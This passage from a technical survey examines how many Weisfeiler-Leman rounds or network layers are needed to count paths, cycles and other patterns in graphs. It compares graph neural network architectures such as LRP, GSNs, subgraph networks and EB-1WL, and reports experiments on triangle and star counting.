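Swapping twice at the same cut restores the original tuple, so the swap matches the k-tuples of the two graphs one-to-one. Each colour therefore appears equally often in both graphs after T rounds. But the two m-cycles contain no induced m-node path, while the 2m-cycle contains 2m of them.

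Each round halves the free run, so the threshold doubles with each additional round. The factor k + 1 can be reduced to k, because the proof treats the positions as a line although they form a circle. At most k occupied positions divide the circle into at most k gaps, so if m is larger than $k \cdot 2^T$, at least one gap has $2^T$ free positions. The cut can pass from position m to position 1, since exchanging all twins at once leaves the 2m-cycle unchanged. T rounds therefore fail to distinguish the two graphs when $m \geq k \cdot 2^T + 1$.

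### Eight-node paths after one round of 3-WL

For k = 3 and T = 1, Theorem 3.9 applies when m ≥ 8. For m = 8, one graph consists of two eight-cycles and the other is a 16-cycle. The triple (1, 4′, 8) occupies positions 1, 4 and 8, so its first free run consists of positions 2 and 3. Cutting at position 2 turns the triple into (1, 4, 8′). In both triples, only the first and last nodes are adjacent.

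One round of 3-WL replaces each entry in turn by all 16 nodes. For the middle entry, some of the replacements are as follows.

| New triple in the two eight-cycles | Cut at | Matching triple in the 16-cycle | Adjacent entries in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 8) | 3 | (1, 2, 8′) | first and second, first and last |
| (1, 2′, 8) | 3 | (1, 2′, 8′) | first and last |
| (1, 3, 8) | 2 | (1, 3′, 8′) | first and last |
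| (1, 7, 8) | 2 | (1, 7′, 8′) | second and last, first and last |
| (1, 1′, 8) | 2 | (1, 1′, 8′) | first and last |

If a node is inserted at position 2, where the cut was, the cut moves to position 3. After another round, inserted nodes could occupy both free positions, and the argument would no longer work for this triple.

The same pair of graphs gives different results for different patterns.

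| Pattern | Kind of count | Two eight-cycles | 16-cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-node path | induced | 0 | 16 |
| Eight-node path | subgraph | 16 | 16 |
| Nine-node path | subgraph | 0 | 16 |
| Eight-cycle | either | 2 | 0 |

Deleting any one edge of an eight-cycle leaves an eight-node path, so the two eight-cycles together contain 16 such paths as subgraphs, as many as the 16-cycle. Comparing these graphs therefore does not show whether one round of 3-WL can count eight-node paths as subgraphs. A nine-node path fits into the 16-cycle but not into an eight-cycle, so the subgraph counts differ for nine-node paths. In general, T rounds of k-WL cannot count, as subgraphs, any path with $(k+1)2^T + 1$ or more nodes.

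### How the theorem stands today

Chen and colleagues proved Theorem 3.9 when nobody knew exactly what k-WL can count after all its iterations. Lanzinger and Barceló's theorem now shows that, for k ≥ 2, k-WL cannot count induced copies of any pattern with more than k nodes, regardless of the number of iterations. This covers every case of Theorem 3.9 for those k. The two results agree at T = 0, where both apply from k + 1 nodes. The threshold in Theorem 3.9 then rises with T, although the actual limit does not change. For example, after three iterations of 3-WL, Theorem 3.9 rules out counting induced paths with 32 or more nodes, but the test cannot count those with four or more.

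The gap is clearest for k = 2. Every node has two neighbours both in a pair of m-cycles and in a single 2m-cycle, so 2-WL never distinguishes these two graphs, for any m. More layers therefore do not help a message-passing network or a 2-IGN count longer induced paths, even though the theorem's threshold grows from 3 to 6, 12 and 24 nodes as T increases.

For k ≥ 3, the test eventually distinguishes the two graphs, and the proof gives a lower bound on how many iterations this takes. The bound can matter for subgraph-counts because k-WL can count some paths with more than k nodes. For each result, the table lists the number of nodes at or above which it rules out the subgraph-count of a path.

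| Test | T = 0 | T = 1 | T = 2 | Any number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-WL | 5 | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| 4-WL | 6 | 11 | 21 | 11 |

The finite-round bound is stronger than the limit for stable colours only at T = 0. It shows, for instance, that 3-WL needs at least one round to count paths with five, six or seven nodes.

Treating the positions as a circle lowers the entry for one round of 4-WL from 11 to 10. 4-WL can therefore count ten-node paths only after at least two rounds. The same pair of graphs also limits how quickly k-WL can count cycles, since only the two m-cycles contain a cycle with m nodes. 3-WL can count seven-cycles, but not in one round, because 7 is larger than 3 × 2. The same is true of 4-WL and nine-cycles.

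Some graphs have treewidth proportional to their number of edges, and merging vertices of a path can produce any connected graph, by following a walk that uses each edge at most twice. Therefore, even after its colours stabilise, k-WL cannot count paths whose length is a certain constant multiple of k. The bound for T iterations adds nothing once $2^T$ exceeds that constant, whatever the value of k.

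The theorem also does not apply directly to networks whose layers each do the work of more than one round of k-WL. According to Geerts's comparison, one k-IGN layer may correspond to k − 1 rounds.

### Walks that double in length

The halving of the free run in the proof has a counterpart in what the test can compute. As before, $W_\ell(u,v)$ is the number of walks with ℓ steps from u to v. A walk of length 2ℓ consists of two walks of length ℓ that meet at some node w, so

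$$W_{2\ell}(u,v) = \sum_w W_\ell(u,w)\, W_\ell(w,v).$$

2-FWL can evaluate this sum in one round. Lichter, Ponomarenko and Schweitzer (2019) prove in *Walk refinement, walk logic, and the iteration number of the Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm* that the colour of (u, v) after t rounds determines the number of walks of length $2^t$ from u to v with each sequence of initial colours. They also note that paths require a logarithmic number of rounds, so the walk length cannot grow faster in general.

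For k ≥ 3, a k-tuple in k-WL can include u, v and w, so its colour after t rounds contains the same walk counts for every pair of its entries. One can count closed walks of length m by placing the k entries around the walk and multiplying the counts for the k segments between them. After T rounds, this method can count closed walks of length up to $m = k \cdot 2^T$. Two m-cycles have 4m more closed walks of length m than a 2m-cycle, because a walk can start at any of their 2m vertices and go once around that vertex's cycle in either direction.

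This shows that the circular version of the bound is exact for these graphs. For k ≥ 3, T rounds of k-WL distinguish two m-cycles from a 2m-cycle if and only if m is at most $k \cdot 2^T$. For m = 1,000, 3-WL needs nine rounds and 4-WL needs eight.

Message passing covers distance much more slowly, because a node learns about only one further step per layer. For example, 1-WL can count a path whose m nodes all have different labels. Suppose the first graph contains this path and another path with the same middle labels but two other labels at its ends. The second graph is identical except that the right-hand end labels of the two paths are swapped. Only the first graph contains the original path.

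The network can detect the exchange only if some node receives the labels from both ends of its path. The middle node is the first to receive both, so T layers are enough only if m is at most 2T + 1. A path with 21 differently labelled nodes therefore needs ten layers. Without labels, depth hardly matters, because one round is enough for every pattern that 1-WL can count.

### Homomorphism counts at limited depth

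Homomorphism counts describe these limits for patterns other than paths and cycles. In the earlier proof for 1-WL and trees, each round corresponds to one level of the tree. T rounds of 1-WL therefore distinguish two graphs exactly when the graphs have different homomorphism counts for some tree of height at most T, where height is the largest number of edges between the root and any other node.

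For higher k, tree decompositions replace trees, but their height is not a good measure, because repeating a bag makes a decomposition taller without changing the pattern. *Going deep and going wide* instead defines the depth of a decomposition, for a given root bag, as the largest number of distinct pattern nodes in the bags along any branch from the root. It then uses the root that minimizes this depth.

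The depth of a six-cycle's decomposition depends on the choice of bags. The chain of four bags used earlier, {1,2,3}, {1,3,4}, {1,4,5} and {1,5,6}, has depth 5 at best. Another decomposition has {1,3,5} at the root, with the bags {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {5,6,1} attached to it. Its bags also have three nodes each, but each branch adds only one node to the root, so the depth is 4.

One round of 3-WL can follow this second decomposition. The triple (u, v, w) stands for the images of nodes 1, 3 and 5, and the round finds the possible images of the nodes between them:

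$$\mathrm{hom}(C_6,G) = \sum_{u,v,w} W_2(u,v)\,W_2(v,w)\,W_2(w,u),$$

where $C_6$ is the six-cycle. The sum is 264 for two six-cycles and 240 for a 12-cycle, so one round of 3-WL separates them.

The general theorem uses the logical formulas with at most k variables from Geerts's proof. Two graphs satisfy the same formulas with up to q nested "there are at least" statements exactly when every pattern with a tree decomposition of width at most k − 1 and depth at most q has the same homomorphism count in both. Dawar, Jakl and Reggio proved this in 2021, and *Going deep and going wide* gives a more elementary proof. The formulas correspond to k-WL, or (k−1)-FWL. Lichter and Vinall-Smeeth state that the number of (k−1)-FWL rounds needed to distinguish two graphs differs by at most k − 1 from the number of nested statements needed.

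A single decomposition has to satisfy the limits on both width and depth. The seven-node path has treewidth 1, so it has a decomposition of width 1. It also has a decomposition of depth 3, which starts at the middle node and then splits each half at its own middle, but this decomposition needs bags with three nodes. With at most two nodes per bag, the decomposition has to follow the path node by node, and the smallest possible depth is 4.

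A pattern's treedepth is the smallest depth of any of its decompositions, whatever the size of the bags. An earlier version of *Going deep and going wide* shows that at larger widths too, some patterns have treewidth at most $k-1$ and treedepth at most $q$ but no decomposition that meets both limits at once. This holds for $q \ge 3$ and $2 \le k-1 \le q/(3+\log_2 q)$. The later version proves that for every pattern without a decomposition that meets both limits, there are two graphs that satisfy the same formulas but have different homomorphism counts from that pattern.

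Seppelt's argument that the terms of a weighted sum cannot always cancel then also applies here. Formulas with k variables and q nested statements determine a subgraph-count exactly when every graph in the pattern's spasm has a decomposition of width at most k − 1 and depth at most q. This describes how depth limits counting more completely than Theorem 3.9 does, because it covers every pattern and shows which counts are possible and which are not. It also explains the result for ten-node paths. Merging the two ends of such a path produces a nine-cycle, and one round of 4-WL cannot determine the number of homomorphisms from it.

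### How many rounds until the colours are stable

The number of colours grows in every round until the colouring is stable, so k-FWL on a graph with n nodes stops after at most $n^k - 1$ rounds. Kiefer and McKay showed that this bound is tight for 1-WL by finding infinite families of graphs on which 1-WL takes n − 1 rounds.

For larger k, the test always takes fewer rounds than the simple bound. The table gives the best known bounds for the folklore tests, with k fixed. The equivalent k-WL test needs at most one round fewer to distinguish two graphs.

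| Test | Folklore name | Always enough | Sometimes necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-WL | 1-FWL | n − 1 | n − 1 |
| 3-WL | 2-FWL | 5(n − 1) | order n |
| 4-WL | 3-FWL | order $n^2$ | order $n^{3/2}$ |
| k-WL, k ≥ 4 | (k−1)-FWL | order $n^{k-2}$ | order $n^{(k-1)/2}$ |

*The Classical Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm Stabilizes in O(n) Rounds* (Döring and Neuen, 2026) proves the upper bounds for 3-WL and above. Fürer showed in 2001 that 2-FWL needs a number of rounds proportional to n on some graphs, so only the constant factor remains open in that case. *Compressing CFI Graphs and Lower Bounds for the Weisfeiler-Leman Refinements* (2023) proves the lower bounds for 4-WL and above by shrinking graphs of the Cai-Fürer-Immerman type while keeping them hard for the test.

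The proof for 2-FWL represents each colour by a matrix with a 1 for every pair of that colour and a 0 elsewhere. If A and B are the matrices of two colours, entry (u, v) of AB is the number of nodes w for which (u, w) has the first colour and (w, v) has the second. The colour of (u, v) in the next round records all these numbers, so every product of two current matrices is a weighted sum of the next round's matrices.

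Lichter and colleagues used this in 2019 to prove a bound of order $n \log n$. In about $\log n$ rounds, the test reaches products long enough that longer ones add nothing new. The weighted sums of these products then form a matrix algebra, a set closed under addition and multiplication. A chain of such algebras of n × n matrices, each strictly larger than the last, has length at most of order n. Multiplying this length by the $\log n$ rounds gives $n \log n$.

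Döring and Neuen removed the logarithm by analyzing the last step of the chain. Just before the matrices fill the whole space, a suitable change of coordinates splits the algebra into blocks. If one block has size b > n/2, the remaining step takes at most about $\log_2(n-b)$ rounds instead of about $2\log_2 n$. Steps that take many rounds are then rare enough to keep the total below 5(n − 1). For higher k, they fix all but two entries of each tuple and apply the result for pairs.

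Grohe, Lichter and Neuen (2023) show in *The Iteration Number of the Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm* that a test of higher dimension can sometimes take fewer rounds. For example, 11-FWL needs on the order of $n^4 \log n$ rounds to distinguish every pair of graphs that 6-FWL does, whereas the best known bound for 6-FWL is of order $n^5$. For graphs of treewidth at most k, (4k+3)-FWL needs only on the order of $\log n$ rounds to distinguish any two that are not isomorphic. But even for treewidth 2, this test is 11-FWL, which colours tuples of 11 nodes.

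In other cases a higher dimension helps much less. For any c from 1 to k − 1, *Truly Supercritical Trade-offs for Resolution, Cutting Planes, Monotone Circuits, and Weisfeiler-Leman* (2024) constructs graphs that k-FWL can distinguish, but for which even (k+c−1)-FWL needs at least on the order of $n^{k/(c+1)}$ rounds. For k = 6 and c = 5, 10-FWL still needs at least on the order of n rounds.

These worst cases have little bearing on counting small patterns. If two graphs take many rounds to distinguish, only patterns with deep tree decompositions can distinguish them, and such patterns have many nodes. A pattern with m nodes, and every graph obtained by merging its nodes, has depth at most m. Therefore, for k ≥ 3, if k-WL can count the pattern as a subgraph at all, it needs at most m + k − 1 rounds, however large the graph is. For example, 3-WL needs between two and nine rounds to count seven-cycles.

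## Ranking other architectures by the patterns they count

Unlike 2-WL, 3-WL can count triangles and cycles of up to seven nodes. But even a PPGN takes time of order $n^3$ per layer. Many architectures are designed to count some of these patterns with less computation. Most of them match no level of k-WL, so we can infer little from the hierarchy about what they count.

### Averaging over orderings of a neighbourhood

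Chen and colleagues designed one such network, Local Relational Pooling (LRP). It uses the egonet of depth l around a node i, which consists of all nodes within l steps of i and all edges among them. If a connected pattern has a central node within l steps of all its other nodes, each copy of the pattern fits inside the depth-l egonet of the graph node at the copy's centre.

LRP puts the nodes in the egonet of a node i in some order, writes out their adjacency table and features in that order, and passes the result to a neural network f. The output of f can depend on the order, so LRP makes the result invariant by averaging over the orders that a breadth-first search from i could produce. If i has ten neighbours, there are still 10! = 3,628,800 such orders at depth 1. The variant LRP-1-3 therefore uses only three neighbours at a time, which reduces the number of orders to 10 × 9 × 8 = 720.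 If node degrees are bounded, the amount of computation grows linearly with n.

To count triangles, f can output 1 if the first two neighbours in the list are adjacent, and 0 otherwise. If node i has d ≥ 3 neighbours and lies in t triangles, the average output is $t / \binom{d}{2}$. A single triangle gives 1/3 at degree 3 but 1/10 at degree 5. LRP can correct this by multiplying the output by a learned factor that depends on the degree, here $\binom{d}{2}$. The sum over all nodes is then three times the number of triangles.

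Each list in LRP-1-3 contains four nodes, so f can also check whether all four are adjacent to one another. LRP-1-3 can therefore count copies of $K_4$, which 3-WL cannot. However, 3-WL can count four-cycles, and one layer of LRP-1-3 cannot. One layer cannot distinguish two separate four-cycles from one eight-cycle, because every egonet of depth 1 in both graphs is a three-node path.

### Counts as input features

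A simpler approach is to count the patterns before training. *Improving Graph Neural Network Expressivity via Subgraph Isomorphism Counting* (Bouritsas, Frasca and colleagues, 2020) introduced Graph Substructure Networks (GSNs). For each node and each chosen pattern, a conventional algorithm counts how often the node occurs in each orbit of the pattern. An ordinary message-passing network then takes these counts as additional node features. A variant attaches the counts to edges instead and is at least as expressive as the node version.

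Decalin and bicyclopentyl each have ten carbon atoms and eleven carbon-carbon bonds, and 1-WL cannot distinguish their carbon skeletons. Decalin consists of two six-atom rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl consists of two five-atom rings joined by a bond. A GSN that receives the number of six-atom rings at each atom can distinguish them. In general, adding subgraph counts of any connected pattern other than a star makes message passing strictly stronger than 1-WL.

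A GSN can count every pattern on its list, whether $K_4$ or a 20-node cycle, so no fixed level of k-WL bounds the expressive power of all GSNs. Counting a pattern with $m$ nodes in a graph with $n$ nodes takes time of order $n^m$ in the worst case, though far less on sparse graphs such as molecules. Each layer then takes time proportional to the number of edges.

How to choose the list is an open problem. If the reconstruction conjecture is true, a list of all patterns with n − 1 nodes would let a GSN distinguish every pair of non-isomorphic n-node graphs, but that list is far too long to use. Short lists can still distinguish many graphs. Bouritsas and colleagues tested strongly regular graphs with up to 35 nodes, in which the number of common neighbours of two nodes depends only on whether they are adjacent. Edge counts for cycles or paths of size up to six distinguished every pair, while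 3-WL distinguishes none.

### Marking one node, or two

Subgraph networks count without a list. They run message passing once for every node u, each time with a mark on u, and then combine the results. In the run for u, two layers are enough for every node v to obtain p(u, v), the number of neighbours it shares with u. The counts for u follow:

$$\text{triangles at } u = \tfrac12 \sum_{v \in N(u)} p(u,v), \qquad \text{four-cycles at } u = \sum_{v \ne u} \binom{p(u,v)}{2}.$$

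In the second formula, v is the corner opposite u, and the other two corners are common neighbours of u and v.

Huang and colleagues proved that subgraph networks cannot determine how many five-cycles, or longer cycles, contain a given node. An earlier paper had claimed that one such design, ID-GNN, could count cycles of any length, but its proof confused paths with walks. The difference matters from length five onwards. A closed walk of five steps from the marked node u can go around a five-cycle, but it can also step to a neighbour a, go around a triangle that contains a but not u, and step back. To subtract such walks, the network would have to count triangles that avoid u.

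The I²-GNN of Huang and colleagues marks a second node, running message passing once for every node i and each neighbour j of i, with different marks on the two. Counting paths from i that start with the step to j then reduces to counting shorter paths from j. The network can count cycles of three to six nodes at node level, including benzene rings, and every connected pattern on three or four nodes.

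The second mark helps distinguish the 4×4 rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph, which 3-WL cannot do. In both graphs, any two adjacent nodes i and j have exactly two common neighbours. With i and j marked, one layer identifies these neighbours and the next determines whether they are adjacent. They are adjacent in the rook's graph, where the four nodes form a $K_4$, but not in the Shrikhande graph. I²-GNNs can therefore distinguish some graphs that 3-WL cannot. They cannot distinguish any graphs that 4-WL cannot.

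A six-cycle fits inside an egonet of depth 3, so each run can be limited to a small egonet. If degrees are bounded, the computation an I²-GNN needs grows linearly with the number of nodes. An I²-GNN needs more computation than a subgraph network by a factor of about the average degree.

*Distance-Restricted Folklore Weisfeiler-Leman GNNs with Provable Cycle Counting Power* also counts the six-cycles through each node u, by running 2-FWL only on pairs of nodes at most two steps apart. Every six-cycle through u contains two nodes that are two steps from u along the cycle. For each such node v, the method multiplies the number of two-edge paths from u to v by the number of four-edge paths, then subtracts the pairs of paths that overlap. Summing over all v counts each cycle twice, so the method halves the total.

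### Loops and triangles in the update rule

*Weisfeiler and Leman Go Loopy* (Paolino, Maskey and colleagues, 2024) extends colour refinement so that a node v collects colours from its neighbours and from paths of up to r edges that connect two of those neighbours without passing through v. Together with v, a path of r edges forms a cycle of r + 2 nodes, and the extended test can count all cycles up to that length. With r = 6, it can count eight-cycles, which 3-WL cannot. For any fixed k, k-WL cannot count long enough cycles, so with a large enough r the loopy test can count cycles that k-WL cannot.

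The amount of computation depends on the number of paths. If no node has more than d neighbours, there are at most $d(d-1)^r/2$ paths of r edges around each node. With d = 4, as for carbon, and r = 4, the bound is 162 paths per atom. With d = 100, it is about 4.8 billion.

Barceló, Jogl and colleagues (2026), in *Message Passing on the Edge*, assign colours to edges instead. Their test, EB-1WL, colours every ordered pair (u, v) of adjacent nodes. In each round the new colour combines

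- the old colour of (u, v);
- the colours of all pairs (u, x) with x adjacent to u;
- the colours of all pairs (v, z) with z adjacent to v;
- for each common neighbour y of u and v, the colours of (u, y) and (v, y), kept together.

Like 2-FWL, the last item records which colours come from the same node y, but only if y completes a triangle.

An example in the paper uses two graphs, each with 16 nodes on a circle. Graph G joins nodes that are 1, 2 or 4 places apart, and graph H joins nodes that are 1, 3 or 4 places apart. In both graphs every node has six neighbours and lies in six triangles, so message passing cannot distinguish them even when given the number of triangles at each node. EB-1WL can, because it also counts the triangles that contain each edge. In G, edges between nodes 1, 2 and 4 places apart lie in two, three and one triangles, respectively, whereas every edge of H lies in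 two. An edge in p triangles is the diagonal of $\binom{p}{2}$ four-cycles, so G contains 16 × (1 + 3 + 0) = 64 four-cycles with a diagonal, and H contains 48 × 1 = 48.

Barceló and colleagues prove that EB-1WL determines the homomorphism counts of all chordal patterns of treewidth at most two. In a chordal graph, every cycle with four or more nodes has an edge between two nodes that are not consecutive on the cycle. The spasms of the four-node path and of the four-cycle with a diagonal contain only chordal graphs of treewidth at most two, so EB-1WL can count both patterns as subgraphs. It cannot count four-cycles, because it gives every edge of a triangle-free regular graph the same colour and so cannot distinguish two disjoint four-cycles from one eight-cycle.

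For a graph with m edges, a round takes time of order αm, where α is the arboricity, the smallest number of forests that together contain all the edges. The algorithm finds the common neighbours of u and v by going through the neighbours of whichever node has the lower degree. Arboricity is usually small in practice. Barceló and colleagues cite 39 datasets in which it never exceeds 201, although the largest graph has 3.7 million nodes.

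### Random starting states

The ceiling of 1-WL applies to networks whose nodes all start with the same state if the graph has no features. Kanatsoulis and Ribeiro (2024), in *Counting Graph Substructures with Graph Neural Networks*, give the nodes independent random numbers $x_j$ with mean 0 and variance 1. The output would then vary from draw to draw, so they take its expected value. Let x be the list of these numbers and A the adjacency matrix. Summing over neighbours once gives Ax, and doing so twice gives A²x. At node i,

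$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Ax)_i\,(A^2x)_i\big] = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(A^2)_{ij} = 2 \times \text{triangles at } i,$$

because products of two different random numbers average to zero. The middle expression is the row sum of the entrywise product that a PPGN uses to count triangles.

The network can count cycles with three to five nodes using expected products of two such sums. With products of three, it can also count six-cycles and four- and five-node cycles with chords, and with products of four, seven-cycles. Kanatsoulis and Ribeiro count eight-cycles and $K_4$ by choosing random inputs whose third moments encode the graph's triangles, which requires an array indexed by triples of nodes.

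The paper assumes that each $x_j$ has mean 0 and all higher moments equal to 1, which is impossible. If the second and fourth moments are both 1, then $x_j$ is always 1 or −1, so its third moment equals its mean, 0. The proofs still work for a variable with a nonzero third moment and a fourth moment other than 3, if one subtracts certain products of second moments from the fourth-order terms.

The published network, Moment-GNN, computes the expected values directly as entrywise products of powers of A, without drawing random numbers, and passes them to ordinary message-passing layers. In practice, this makes it close to a GSN whose input features come from matrix products.

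### Describing a network by a set of patterns

Analysing designs one pattern at a time leaves gaps, and it does not show whether two designs differ in some other way. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Weisfeiler-Lehman*, describe an architecture M by a whole set of patterns, $\mathcal{F}^M$, which they call its homomorphism expressivity. The set must meet two conditions:

- M fails to distinguish two graphs exactly when every pattern in $\mathcal{F}^M$ has the same number of homomorphisms into both;
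- for every pattern outside $\mathcal{F}^M$, there are two graphs that M cannot distinguish but that have different numbers of homomorphisms from it.

Under these conditions, the homomorphism counts from $\mathcal{F}^M$ contain exactly the information about a graph that M can use. For k-FWL, the set consists of all patterns of treewidth at most k. Zhang and colleagues found the sets for several designs that require less computation.

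| Network | Patterns in its set |
|---|---|
| Message passing | forests |
| Subgraph network | patterns that become forests after deleting one suitable node |
| Local 2-GNN | patterns with a strong nested ear decomposition |
| Local 2-FGNN | patterns with an almost-strong nested ear decomposition |
| PPGN (3-WL) | patterns of treewidth at most 2 |

Local 2-GNN keeps a state for every pair (u, v). It updates the state from the pairs (w, v) with w adjacent to u and the pairs (u, w) with w adjacent to v. Local 2-FGNN instead uses the states of (w, v) and (u, w) jointly for each w adjacent to u or v. Each layer of either network takes about as much computation as a layer of a subgraph network on the whole graph, which is of order n times the number of edges.

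A nested ear decomposition splits a pattern into paths, each attached at one or both ends to an earlier path. If two paths attach to the same earlier path at both ends, the stretches they span on it must lie either side by side or one inside the other. In a strong decomposition, one must lie inside the other, and in an almost-strong decomposition the same rule holds except for stretches of a single edge.

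Each set in the table is strictly larger than the one above it, so the networks' power to distinguish graphs increases in the same order. The k-WL hierarchy cannot express this ranking because the three middle networks all lie between 2-WL and 3-WL, and it has no level there. The sets also show which patterns one network can count and another cannot. For example, Local 2-GNN can count two triangles joined by an edge, but a subgraph network cannot, because deleting any one node leaves at least one triangle intact.

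The same pattern shows that neither subgraph networks nor EB-1WL is stronger than the other, although both lie strictly between 2-WL and 3-WL.

| Homomorphisms from | Subgraph network | EB-1WL | 3-WL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | yes | yes | yes |
| Four-cycle | yes | no | yes |
| Two triangles with an edge between them | no | yes | yes |
| $K_4$ | no | no | no |

Zhang and colleagues generalise the k-FWL rule for subgraph counts. A network can count a pattern if and only if its set contains every graph in the pattern's spasm. The table gives the largest cycle and path, in nodes, that each network can count. At node level, a path must start at the given node.

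| Network | Cycles, whole graph | Cycles, per node | Paths, whole graph | Paths, per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing | none | none | 3 | 3 |
| Subgraph network | 7 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Local 2-GNN, Local 2-FGNN and 3-WL | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Subgraph networks can thus count cycles of up to seven nodes in the whole graph, the same limit as 3-WL, even though they cannot count five-cycles at a single node. At node level, deleting the marked node must leave a forest in every graph formed by merging nodes of the cycle. If u, a, b, c and d form a five-cycle with u marked, merging a with d produces a triangle on a, b and c with u attached to a, and deleting u leaves the triangle. At graph level, one may delete a instead, which leaves a forest. Subgraph networks cannot count eight-cycles even at graph level, because a closed walk of eight steps can go around two separate triangles and cross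 the edge between them twice, and deleting one node cannot break both triangles.

With k marked nodes, the set consists of all patterns that become forests after deleting at most k nodes. Two marks are therefore enough to count $K_4$, which 3-WL cannot count. However, two marks are not enough for a chain of three triangles joined by edges, which 3-WL can count, because deleting two nodes leaves at least one triangle intact. *Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks with Hierarchical Node Individualization* (2025) nests the marking, starting new runs with further marks inside each run. With enough levels of nesting, such a network can compute the homomorphism count of any given pattern.

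### Spectra, line graphs and hypergraphs

*Homomorphism Expressivity of Spectral Invariant Graph Neural Networks* (Gai, Du and colleagues, 2025) analyses networks that use the eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix. In these networks, every node collects states from all other nodes, along with the eigenvalues and the corresponding entries of the matrices that project onto the eigenspaces. The patterns whose homomorphisms these networks can count are exactly the parallel trees, which are trees with each edge replaced by one or more paths between the same two nodes. One iteration is enough to count cycles with up to six nodes, and further iterations extend this to seven.

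Each iteration of a spectral network adds one level to the depth of the parallel trees it can count. Two triangles joined by an edge form a parallel tree of depth 2, so a spectral network with two iterations can count a pattern that subgraph networks cannot. With one iteration, spectral networks are strictly weaker than subgraph networks. With two, they are incomparable, and Local 2-GNN is stronger than both. The eigenvalues alone determine the homomorphism counts of a single node, a single edge and all cycles, but of no other connected pattern.

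Yang (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Implicit Line-Graph Higher-Order Weisfeiler-Leman*, uses more computation than 3-WL to count additional patterns. The line graph of G has a node for every edge of G and joins two of these nodes if the edges share an endpoint. Yang proves that 3-WL on the line graph is strictly stronger than 3-WL on G, for connected graphs other than the triangle and the star with three leaves. For 1-WL and 2-WL, switching to the line graph makes the test weaker.

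One round of the test on pairs of edges determines the number of copies of $K_4$. Two disjoint edges of $G$ have four common neighbours in the line graph exactly when their four endpoints form a $K_4$. Each $K_4$ contains three such pairs of edges, so the rook's graph has 24 such pairs and the Shrikhande graph has none. The test stores $m^2$ pairs for a graph with $m$ edges. For either of these graphs, that is 2,304 pairs of edges, compared with 256 pairs of nodes. Neither this test nor 4-WL is stronger than the other.

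*The Width Wall* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026) classifies 15 architectures for hypergraphs by the generalised hypertree width of the patterns they can count. Some of these networks first replace each hyperedge with ordinary edges between all its nodes. If the replacement records only which nodes share a hyperedge, it loses even the number of hyperedges. For example, four nodes become a $K_4$ whether the hyperedges are all four possible triples or only three of them.

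### Why not use an existing counting algorithm?

In 2020, the NeurIPS meta-reviewer of Chen and colleagues' paper recommended acceptance but asked why one shouldn't count patterns with an existing algorithm and give the counts to the network as node features. Fast algorithms already count small patterns, and one of them, EVOKE, counts the orbits of all five-node patterns. Chen and colleagues replied that a network could learn which labelled patterns matter. The meta-reviewer considered this a much better motivation and suggested adding precomputed counts to the experiments on real tasks.

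Bouritsas and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on ZINC, where the task is to predict a chemical property of molecules. Adding ring counts reduced the mean absolute error of a message-passing network from 0.209 to 0.115, while the best LRP model of Chen and colleagues had an error of 0.223. The networks differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of precomputing the counts, but it gives no reason to prefer learned counting when the relevant patterns are rings. The improvement from adding ring counts also supports Chen and colleagues' premise that pattern counts matter for predicting molecular properties.

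The choice of patterns made a large difference, however. Counts of paths and trees gave the nodes more distinctive features than ring counts did and improved the fit to the training data, but the error on new molecules stayed close to that of the network without counts. Precomputing counts worked well on ZINC because chemists already know that rings are important.

Labels make it harder to list the patterns. With ten types of atom, there are 220 different labelled triangles and 86,185 different labelled six-atom rings, even without bond types. If the features are continuous, no finite list covers all cases. LRP needs no list because f receives the features of all the nodes in a copy together.

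Message passing cannot always recover the labelled counts from unlabelled ones. Suppose every node lies in exactly one triangle and has two red and two blue neighbours. Even with triangle counts as inputs, message passing gives all nodes of the same colour the same state, so it cannot determine whether the triangles are single-coloured or mixed.

ten Cate, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of Deep Homomorphism Networks over Relational Databases*, prove a general result of this kind. In a deep homomorphism network, each layer goes through all homomorphisms from a pattern and combines learned functions of the current states of the nodes involved. Such networks are strictly more expressive than message-passing networks with precomputed homomorphism counts as features.

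Chen and colleagues' reply is therefore sound as a claim about what networks can express, but the evidence that LRP actually finds the relevant patterns is weaker. In their counting experiments, they chose a pattern in advance and trained the networks to predict its counts. Their molecular experiments measured prediction error without identifying the patterns LRP used. For a short list of unlabelled patterns that are known to matter, an existing algorithm is the better choice because it counts them exactly and needs no training.

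## How well trained networks count in practice

The theorems in the earlier sections concern what some choice of weights can achieve on every possible graph. In practice, training has to find the weights, and a dataset contains only some graphs. In 2020, Chen and colleagues trained networks on random graphs, and ordinary message passing made large errors when counting triangles. In 2025, Pellizzoni and colleagues trained similar networks on molecules, and they counted most patterns almost perfectly. Both results are consistent with the theorems, but could not have been derived from them.

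### Random graphs

Chen and colleagues generated two datasets of 5,000 graphs each. In the first, every graph has ten nodes, and each pair of nodes shares an edge with probability 0.3. For the second, they generated random regular graphs with 10 to 30 nodes of degree 5 or 6, then deleted as many random edges from each graph as it has nodes. They used 30% of each dataset for training, 20% for validation and 50% for testing, and they trained each model five times with different random seeds.

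The table shows the lowest error of the five runs. The error is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true counts, so always predicting the average count would give an error of 1. GCN, the graph convolutional network of Kipf and Welling, is a widely used message-passing network.

| Network | Triangles, random | Three-leaf stars, random | Triangles, regular with deletions | Three-leaf stars, regular with deletions |
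|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.678 | 0.436 | 1.82 | 2.63 |
| GIN | 0.123 | 0.00016 | 0.470 | 0.00037 |
| 2-IGN | 0.098 | 0.00054 | 0.262 | 0.012 |
| PPGN | $5 \times 10^{-8}$ | $4 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-6}$ | $8.5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| LRP-1-3 | $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{-6}$ |

Graphs in the first dataset contain an average of 3.2 triangles and 22.7 three-leaf stars. GIN's typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.95 triangles but 0.22 stars, so rounding its output usually gives the right number of stars. PPGN's typical error on triangles is below 0.001. Most of this fits the theory, according to which GIN and 2-IGN can count stars but not triangles, while PPGN and LRP can count both.

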